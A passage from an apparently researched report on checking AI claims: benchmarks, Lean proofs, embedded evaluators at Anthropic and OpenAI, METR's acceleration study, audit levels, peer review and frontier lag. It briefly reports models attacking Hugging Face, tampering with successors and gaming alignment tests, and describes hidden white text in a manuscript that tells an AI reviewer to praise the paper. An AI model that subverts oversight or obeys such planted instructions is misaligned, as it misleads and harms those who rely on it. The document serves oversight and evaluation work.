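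Rankings are also not enough to answer many of the questions that people now ask about AI. A company choosing between two models may need to know only which is better, but a regulator may need to know whether either could help an amateur make a weapon. A ranking on a chemistry test doesn't settle that, because the higher-scoring model could still be either harmless or dangerous.

### Hardt's doubts about language models

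Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", and his defence of them applies mainly to the ImageNet era. Quanta Magazine reports that he now considers them fundamentally broken but repairable. In his book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), and the essay of the same name, he looks for ways to give them a scientific basis.

Hardt's main worry is training on the test task. In the ImageNet contest everyone used the same training data, while a language model learns from vast amounts of web text that outsiders can't inspect. Even if the model has never seen the test questions, its developer may have trained it on many similar ones. Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who has prepared better for the exam. A comparison of 56 language models on the benchmarks MMLU and GSM8K found that newer models clearly beat older ones trained with the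 same amount of computing, but this advantage vanished after researchers gave all the models the same additional training on the tasks.

As a remedy, Hardt proposes training every model on the same task data before testing it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), from his group, starts from the problem that current benchmarks rank models differently even when they target similar skills. As its title indicates, training the models on the same data first brings the rankings closer together. But this procedure measures what a model could do after further training, while customers use the model as it is. Outsiders also can't apply it to a closed model unless the company lets them train it.

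Combining many tasks into one ranking creates another problem. Suppose model A beats model B on three tasks out of five, and a leaderboard orders models by their average rank. A leads with 1.4 to B's 1.6. Now a weak model C enters, finishing last on A's three tasks but between B and A on the other two. A's average rank worsens to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Hardt's essay uses voting theory to argue that more varied tasks necessarily make a ranking more sensitive to such irrelevant changes.

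Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. The best methods now read the handwritten digits of MNIST, once widely used to test new ideas, with about 99.87% accuracy. One response is a dynamic benchmark, for which people keep collecting questions that the latest model gets wrong. Hardt's group has proved that progress on such a benchmark can stall after a few rounds, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

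When models surpass the people who mark their answers, evaluators may turn to AI judges, but these favour their own output. Statisticians can correct the bias with a small number of human marks. But Hardt reports that when the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human marks would.

Recht (2026), in *Benchmarking Culture*, is less hopeful about a repair. He expects customers to judge generative AI by what they pay for, and says no leaderboard will help them. He also complains that researchers who experiment with prompts on a closed model are only studying a commercial product.

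The field's history supports opening models far more than it supports trusting today's public leaderboards of closed ones. A contest between closed models resembles the Netflix Prize, in which competitors kept their methods secret. Donoho considers such contests incompatible with frictionless reproducibility, and he warns that a secret method may be a set of random tweaks that won by luck.

### Claims that carry their own proof

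Some claims can be checked without an open model or a leaderboard. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the 18th century that no four fifth powers of positive whole numbers add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin disproved this with a single counterexample: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone with a calculator can check it without knowing who found it or how.

Lean, a proof checker, extends this to long arguments. An author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If an AI model writes a proof that Lean accepts, no referee has to establish that the theorem is true. The model's developer can keep the model secret without weakening the proof.

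People still have to check that the formal statement means what its author says it means. Fermat's last theorem, for example, says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If someone forgets the word "positive", Lean will correctly accept a refutation, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An accepted proof is also incomplete evidence of capability, because it doesn't show how much help people gave the model or how many other problems it failed to solve.

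Novelty is a separate matter. In October 2025, OpenAI employees announced on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, objected that the model had found existing papers containing the solutions. His site listed the problems as open only because he didn't know of those papers. Kevin Weil, the OpenAI executive whose post had attracted the most attention, deleted it within days.

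The correction came far faster than a journal's would have, because the problems and papers were public and an expert cared about the answer. Lean would not have helped, since it would have accepted old proofs as readily as new ones. The episode is also weak evidence of what AI can do in mathematics today. AI systems have since solved well-known open problems, in some cases with proofs checked in Lean.

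Other capability claims vary widely in how much the public can check.

| Claim about an AI model | What the public can check |
|---|---|
| It proved a theorem or found a counterexample | The truth of the result, from the proof alone; its novelty, by searching the literature |
| It wrote a faster program | The speed and the output, by running the program |
| It found a flaw in some software | The flaw, once its discoverer publishes the details |
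| It beats another model on a public test | The scores, if both models are available; seldom whether both had the same preparation |
| It can do a professional's job | Samples of its work, but not how it would perform across the whole job |
| It has sped up its developer's own research | Almost nothing without the company's internal records |
| It cannot do something dangerous, or almost never misbehaves | A single counterexample can refute the claim, but no published example can prove it |

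Published data can let outsiders check more, as their reanalyses of METR's results have shown. But the claims at the bottom of the table depend on records that companies keep private and on what a model does across a huge number of uses. Much of the evidence for a model's safety is of this kind, so even a large number of online critics can't correct it quickly.

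## The case for independent inspection with inside access

When a company claims that AI has sped up its own research, the evidence is mostly private. It includes test scores of unreleased models, spending on computing and the experience of its staff. A referee who receives only the company's paper can judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence presented, but can't tell what the company left out or miscounted. The company could publish its records, but some of them would help attackers or competitors. Supporters of the third position therefore want independent people to read the records inside the company and report to everyone else. Financial auditors do roughly this for investors, who seldom see a company's ledgers themselves.

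Tests of a finished model can also come too late, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model could do harm inside the company developing it long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model in use. Apollo's main example is an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument, because it wants to do inspections with inside access itself.

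METR had already found faults of this kind in the spring of 2026. Anthropic argued in its February Risk Report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) read the report along with private material and concluded in May that the evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence, including its own tests, supported that conclusion. A journal referee might have objected to the survey's design, but would probably have needed the individual answers to notice the missing one.

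### Levels of assurance and conditions of independence

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, turn this idea into a detailed proposal. Auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, since a test of one model can't show who has access to it or how managers respond to a warning. The audits would cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

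Not every audit justifies the same confidence, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. Auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- At level 2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company more broadly.
- At level 3, auditors take even less for granted. Nobody yet has the technical and organisational means to do this.
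- At level 4, which is also out of reach for now, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. A clean report at either level would mean that the auditors found no serious problem in what they saw, but the company could still have hidden something.

They also set conditions for independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people who move between a company and an auditor would face a cooling-off period. Standard contract terms would prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The public might get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board, executives and in some cases regulators would read the full version. Because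 a model can change within days, each finding would state the conditions under which it remains valid.

Two of the conditions are based on problems in financial auditing. An auditor whose income depends on the audited company has a reason to please it, so Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the PCAOB, the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Contributors to the paper include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which now inspect AI companies, though not every contributor endorses every claim.

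### Who may publish, redact and delay

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised the same. The arrangements that followed differ a good deal.

*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees now work at Anthropic with company equipment and internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) stresses that they can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Under older terms, which still applied to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could block publication or redact any part. It did neither for that review, and METR changed none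 of its conclusions.

Anthropic can still require redactions. For the study that METR published in November, it could require METR to redact any non-public information, which is most of what an inspector learns inside a company. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. Anthropic also uses the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

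On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that the company had already asked in September for time to fix problems before publication. A delay is reasonable for a weakness that attackers could exploit, but a long one could leave readers with a report on an outdated model.

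| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Particular terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
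| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | The main readers are OpenAI's researchers; some findings become public |

Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule on conversations keeps rumours out of the reports, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence from worried employees. The right to explain such limits was essential to Apollo, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

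Transluce published its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December its staff can use several models, at least one of them internal-only, and read their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for further access, but Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full findings. The public won't see the findings on internal-only models, although inside access matters most for those models if Apollo is right that some of the worst dangers arise before release.

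Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz considers all four organisations good choices and the investigations valuable, but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval approaches Apollo, for example, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

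By the levels described above, METR's position at Anthropic looks like a step from level 1 towards level 2. The agreements at OpenAI are narrower and arguably closer to level 1.

### METR's study of progress at Anthropic

METR's study, published on 5 November, is the best test so far of what inside access can achieve. METR set out to measure how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined benchmark scores, computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

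METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

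Other defensible ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, a year would bring only about five extra weeks of progress at the old rate. The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The choice of method matters at least as much as the statistical error, and readers who see only "twice as fast" will miss this. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

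METR then guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident faster growth in computing did not explain the change, but thought factors other than AI played a larger role in late 2025. The 80% figure is a judgement with substantial uncertainty, and outsiders cannot recalculate it.

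According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence because rival developers could use the details to move faster. METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. Readers therefore can't assume that seeing this material would settle the matter.

Outsiders can still test part of the argument. They can track the scores of released models on public benchmarks, try other start dates and statistical methods, and see whether Anthropic's recent models stand out. They can also consult METR's table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But they can't check the scores of unreleased models, the interviews or the internal computing data.

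Brinsa (2026) complains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public got the verdict without the evidence, and points to an omission that only an insider could have found. In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement accurately reflected its central estimate, but left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was.

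Lorica has a different reservation, which is that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may not extend to messier work. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models. He still considers the central finding significant. NPR reports that the study has prompted calls for new regulation, even though legislators can't examine most of the key evidence.

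### Rules with legal force

The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary, but some outside checks now have a legal basis. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is one way for companies to show that they comply.

The Code's chapter on safety and security commits signatories to evaluations with high scientific and technical rigour. It requires internal validity (the result doesn't come from a flaw in the test), external validity (the result also holds outside the test) and reproducibility. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model. They are exempt if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if they search early and find no qualified evaluator. They must also give the EU's AI Office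 a report on the model, so a regulator may read evidence that the public can't. This outside testing is a much narrower task than inspecting a whole company.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. Developers can't lawfully skip them, whereas they can end a voluntary pilot when it becomes uncomfortable. How much the audits reveal will depend on who qualifies as independent and what standard the auditors apply.

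### Can inspectors be independent?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and dependent on access that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. He also rejects Amodei's comparison with the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, because METR has no comparable authority.

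Gyges wrote this in September, before METR got the right to publish without a veto, and METR has since contradicted Anthropic in public. But his point about authority still holds, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't force it to do anything.

Money is a smaller problem in these cases than in financial auditing. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI, but both receive computing resources for the work. METR also acknowledges that several companies have provided access and free model use for its research and engineering. Goodfire's role is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

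Inspectors also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

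Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because the investigation and the messages are private. A company may legitimately discipline people who mishandle secrets, even if they had good motives. But employees who don't know what they are allowed to share might stop talking to evaluators. Written rules on what staff may tell an inspector, with protection for those who follow them, would help whichever account is right.

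Secrecy also weakens the checks within an evaluator's own organisation. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the company but leaves fewer colleagues to catch a mistake. An evaluator that works with several companies can at least compare them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Confidential reviewers who see evidence that the public can't could be another safeguard.

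Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, has a more basic doubt, which is that AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify. An accountant can compare a company's books with established rules, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. A good score on a company's alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to pass them. Cotra thinks that outside evaluators are valuable, but that the field can't develop standards if it relies on private judgement, so more of the evidence should be public.

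Her objection applies fully to verdicts such as "catastrophic risk is low", which rest on the inspectors' judgement no matter how much they have seen. It applies much less to factual checks. METR did not need a science of AI risk to find a miscounted survey answer, or to work out that an indicator behind the claim "not yet by a factor of 2" was 1.97.

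## Whether peer review catches misleading results, and in time

Critics of peer review doubt that reviewers catch the errors that matter, and expect the evaluated model to be out of date by the time the paper appears. Researchers have measured how consistent reviewers are and how far published papers lag behind the best models, but they know much less about how many misleading results reviewers stop.

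### What a reviewer sees

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues chaired the NeurIPS programme in 2021 and describe how it handled 9,122 submissions in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). Authors submitted by 28 May, received the first reviews on 3 August and learned the decision on 28 September. They had a week to answer the reviews before the reviewers' discussion began, and could exchange further comments after that. Almost every paper had at least three reviews by August. More than 8,000 people reviewed the papers without pay.

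Reviewers received each paper without its authors' names, along with a checklist on which the authors had answered questions about reproducibility, transparency and ethics. They were expected to assess a batch of papers and join the discussions. Beygelzimer and colleagues do not list rerunning experiments among the reviewers' duties, and NeurIPS reviewers still don't have to read the supplementary material. A reviewer of a 5,000-question benchmark may therefore see only the handful of questions printed in the paper. If the tested model is closed, rerunning the test would also cost money, and the company may have changed the model since.

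This limits what reviewers can find. A careful reader can spot a missing comparison, a missing margin of error, or a conclusion broader than the data. But errors in the answer key, a bug in the scoring program, test questions in the training data, and runs that the authors left out may not be visible in a well-written paper.

Reviewers also let visible faults through. Few of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues examined checked whether a difference between models could be due to chance, though all had passed review. NeurIPS accepted METR's paper on time horizons, whose method critics dispute. Reviewed papers in several sciences contain results inflated by test data that leaked into training. We can't calculate reviewers' success rate from these cases, because nobody counts the papers they rightly rejected.

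### Two committees, one paper

NeurIPS has twice measured how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. In 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues copied a random 10% of submissions and assigned the copies to different reviewers and area chairs (the senior researchers who recommend a decision). The committees didn't know about the copies, but the authors did, and they had to answer each set of reviews separately and keep the experiment secret. In 2014, the organisers split the whole pool of reviewers in two for the papers in the experiment.

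| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same figure if committees had drawn lots | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Because committees reject most papers, two committees that chose papers at random would still often agree. At the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7%, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of the papers. The real committees disagreed on 203 of the 882 papers, or 23.0%.

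In the 2014 experiment, each committee accepted about 200 papers, but they agreed on only 99, so different reviewers would have changed about half of the list. Random selection would have changed 77% of it. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), which revisits the experiment, reports that commentators at the time similarly concluded that the committees had done better than random, "but not by a very large margin".

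The 23% rate slightly understates disagreement, because it treats 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews as cases of agreement. Without these papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%. But area chairs marked many decisions as ones that could have gone either way. If those count as agreement, the disagreement rate on all 882 papers falls to 16.0%.

An acceptance does carry some information. A paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first committee rejected. But committees also judge novelty and interest, so their approval is a weak sign that a result is correct.

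How the organisers resolved the disagreements supports this reading. They accepted a duplicated paper if either committee wanted it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw. They rejected only four papers on that ground, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether the flaw was fatal. Few of the disagreements, then, arose because one committee had caught a fatal flaw. The four cases are still worrying, because another committee had recommended each of those papers, one of them for special attention as a "spotlight". Neither experiment used papers with known errors, so we can't tell how often both committees miss one.

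Honours such as spotlights are even less reliable. One committee chose 29 papers for an oral presentation or a spotlight and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only three. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. Although submissions had risen more than fivefold since 2014, the committees were about as inconsistent as before.

### DeepSeek-R1 in *Nature*

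A journal can be more thorough because its editors choose referees for each paper and can send it back for revision until they are satisfied. The best example in AI is the review of R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released with a preprint in January 2025. The reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* on 17 September. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a *Nature* news report reprinted by *Scientific American*. *Nature* welcomed the precedent in an editorial, *Bring us your LLMs* (2025).

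*Nature* published the referees' reports and the authors' replies with the paper, so outsiders can see what the referees asked for. This was optional for authors until June 2025, when *Nature* made it automatic for new submissions that it publishes as research articles (Nature, 2025).

In response to the referees, DeepSeek's team toned down language that made the model sound human. They also clarified technical details, including the kinds of data they had trained the model on, and said more about its safety. Press reports that January had described a suspicion that the team trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. In their replies to the referees, they said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from the web, which contains AI-generated text.

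The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* is the most useful part for judging the scores, because it explains how the team looked for contamination. They deleted any training text that shared a sequence of ten words with a test question or its solution, which removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. For the later stages of training, they took mathematics problems only from competitions held before 2023. They claim that these measures ensure the scores reflect real problem-solving, but concede in the next paragraph that their filter can't catch a reworded question. Benchmarks released before 2024 may therefore be contaminated.

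This concession helps readers decide which scores to trust. R1 scored 78.8% on problems from the 2024 Chinese national mathematics olympiad, which took place after the base model's training data ended in July 2024, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain that score. GPQA-Diamond was published before that cutoff, so memorisation could have raised R1's score on it.

Peer review left gaps in DeepSeek's testing and disclosure. DeepSeek found it hard to access OpenAI's o1 from mainland China, so it compared R1 with o1 using OpenAI's own published scores. The supplement gives 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for o1 on AIME 2024, a mathematics exam, but DeepSeek ran only the R1 test. The company also released only samples of its training data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* calls for compulsory data documentation and independent audits, which would go well beyond what *Nature* required.

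Some of the human-sounding language also survived review. Guo and colleagues still describe an "aha moment", when the model began to write "wait" much more often while reconsidering its answers, and say it let them witness "the power and beauty of RL" (reinforcement learning). In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati objects that people have read too much human thinking into the model's output. The paper measured how often the model wrote "wait", but the claim that the model is reflecting is an interpretation, and the referees evidently let both stand.

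One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, called the review "a very welcome precedent". He couldn't be completely sure that R1 had not learned from OpenAI's models, but he was reassured because other laboratories had tried DeepSeek's training method and got results suggesting that it worked without such copying. The referees obtained a clear statement from the company on this question, but the other laboratories' results were better evidence.

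The review also came too late for most of the people who acted on the claims. US share prices had fallen sharply in January, and people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times by the time the reviewed paper appeared. *Nature*'s review improved the permanent record, but only after people had formed their opinions of the model. Eight months would also have been far too long for a company deciding whether to release a model.

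### Overloaded reviewers, and AI ones

Few papers get the attention that R1 did. AAAI, another large AI conference, received about 29,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting and sent 22,977 of them to full review. ICLR had about 7,400 papers to review in 2024 and 11,700 in 2025, which took nearly 47,000 reviews. Some venues now require qualified authors to review other papers, which adds reviewers, though some may be unwilling.

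Many reviewers already use AI. Liang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that in most of the conferences and journals they analysed, 7–15% of reviews showed AI use beyond grammar correction. The organisers of AAAI's 2026 meeting added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of every paper.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI with unusually good human reviewers. They used 124 papers that university faculty had sent to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives scholars feedback on drafts before they submit them to a journal. The service pays outside experts well and asks them to read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half. Of 74 authors surveyed, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

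King and Worthington had Claude Opus 4.8 review each paper twice, once with the same instructions as the human experts and no tools, and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the AI and human reviews without being told which was which. Because AI judges can be biased toward AI writing, the researchers also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, checked claims in the reviews against the manuscripts, and had former journal editors judge a sample.

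The AI reviews were better than the human reviews on every criterion, by wide margins. They cited no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third that of the human reviews. King and Worthington had expected a mixed result.

This is strong evidence that AI can write more useful comments than a paid expert, but weaker evidence that it would stop a misleading result. rapidPeer asks its reviewers to help the author, not to decide whether a paper meets a journal's standard. The comparison shows which review was better, but testing error detection would require papers with errors that the researchers already knew about. The people who wrote these drafts also wanted honest criticism and had no reason to trick the reviewer.

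Authors who want an acceptance have a reason to prefer AI reviewers. King and Worthington cite earlier research in which AI reviewers were too lenient, failed to recognise novelty, stated errors confidently and were open to manipulation. For example, an author can hide white text in a manuscript that instructs the model to praise the paper. Two recent comparisons of AI and human reviews at medical journals had conflicting results. For 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

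Better models may stop inventing sources, and the new results suggest that they largely have. Manipulation is harder to prevent, because an author can do it without hidden text. Anyone who expects an AI review can ask the same model for one before submitting, revise, and repeat until the review lists no problems. This resembles tuning a model on its test set. The final draft may be better, or it may only have lost the features that the model flags. Errors would also be harder to correct if every conference used the same model, because a flaw it missed could pass everywhere, whereas a different human committee may catch what the first one missed.

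Wilder, in *What's next for machine learning peer review?*, thinks that language models already assess soundness better than the average conference review, for example by finding errors in proofs, mistakes in code and departures from standard practice. He also wants this ability properly tested rather than judged on impressions. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) calls on developers of AI review tools to state how they think the signals their tools use relate to scientific quality. If a tool rewards long lists of experiments, researchers will add experiments whether or not they make the conclusions sounder.

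AI reviewers could help most with the checks that people skip. A model can read all 5,000 questions in a benchmark, compare the supplement with the abstract and run the code overnight. But like a human referee, it can't discover that a company left out an unfavourable test.

### How far papers lag behind the best models

A correct paper can still mislead if its readers think it describes current AI. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) looked for this problem. From 112,303 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026, it identified 18,574 that tested named language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. An AI model did the sorting and most of the reading, usually from the title and abstract alone, and two people checked a sample.

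Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure how outdated the tested models were. Epoch AI calculates the index from scores on many benchmarks, using a method from exam design that estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, a difference of 7.9 points.

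For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor compared the score of the best model tested with that of the best model publicly available on the day of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which they could calculate it. The best public score rose by about 12.5 points a year in this period, so the median paper was roughly ten months behind. The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year, because the models researchers tested improved only about two-thirds as fast as the best public models.

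The size of the gap depends heavily on the test date, which only 18.4% of papers with readable full text gave. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a test date 180 days before publication, and then tried other intervals.

| Date of the test | Median gap in points |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Assumed to be 180 days earlier | 10.45 |
| Assumed to be 365 days earlier | 3.83 |
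| Stated in the paper (746 papers) | 3.52 |

An earlier test date makes the gap smaller, because the best model available then was weaker. So one possible reason for the low figure of 3.52 is that many authors ran their tests more than 180 days before publication. In that case, they would have chosen fairly up-to-date models, and the delay would have come after testing.

The 746 papers may also differ from the others. A date appeared in 28% of medical papers but only 5% of papers on coding. The odds of giving a date were also three to five times as high for papers on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as for papers on models from smaller developers. Authors who record the date may be more careful and choose newer models. Gringras and Salahshoor do not settle on an explanation. If these differences matter, 3.52 would be a poor estimate for the whole literature.

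Of these figures, 14.84 is the most relevant to someone who reads a paper when it comes out. It is roughly the gap between the tested model and the best one available at publication, and it hardly depends on when the authors ran their test. At the frontier's average pace, that gap is about 14 months.

Not all of this can be blamed on peer review. The 18,574 papers include preprints, and Gringras and Salahshoor say their design can't isolate the effect of review. Cost and access may matter too, since many researchers test a cheap or free model when the same company offers a better one. The estimate also depends on how one interprets papers that don't specify a model version. Many authors wrote only "ChatGPT", which the main analysis treats as GPT-3.5. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead inferred the version from the date, the median gap fell to 9.01. In a separate study of 11,628 records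 on medical language models, Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured how old the tested models were at publication and also found a growing lag.

### When a true result understates AI

Testing an old model is not a problem if the paper says plainly which model it tested. But Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about "AI" or language models in general (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). The odds of such a claim rose by about 23% each publication year. Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 2.2% stated in the abstract whether the mode was on, and 21.2% did so in the full text.

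They imagine a clinical study of GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without tools, web search or a reasoning mode. The model does badly, and the abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads it decides that no current system can help. The researchers measured their model correctly, and the reviewers may have found no mistake in the statistics, but the study didn't test the other systems that the doctor has now ruled out.

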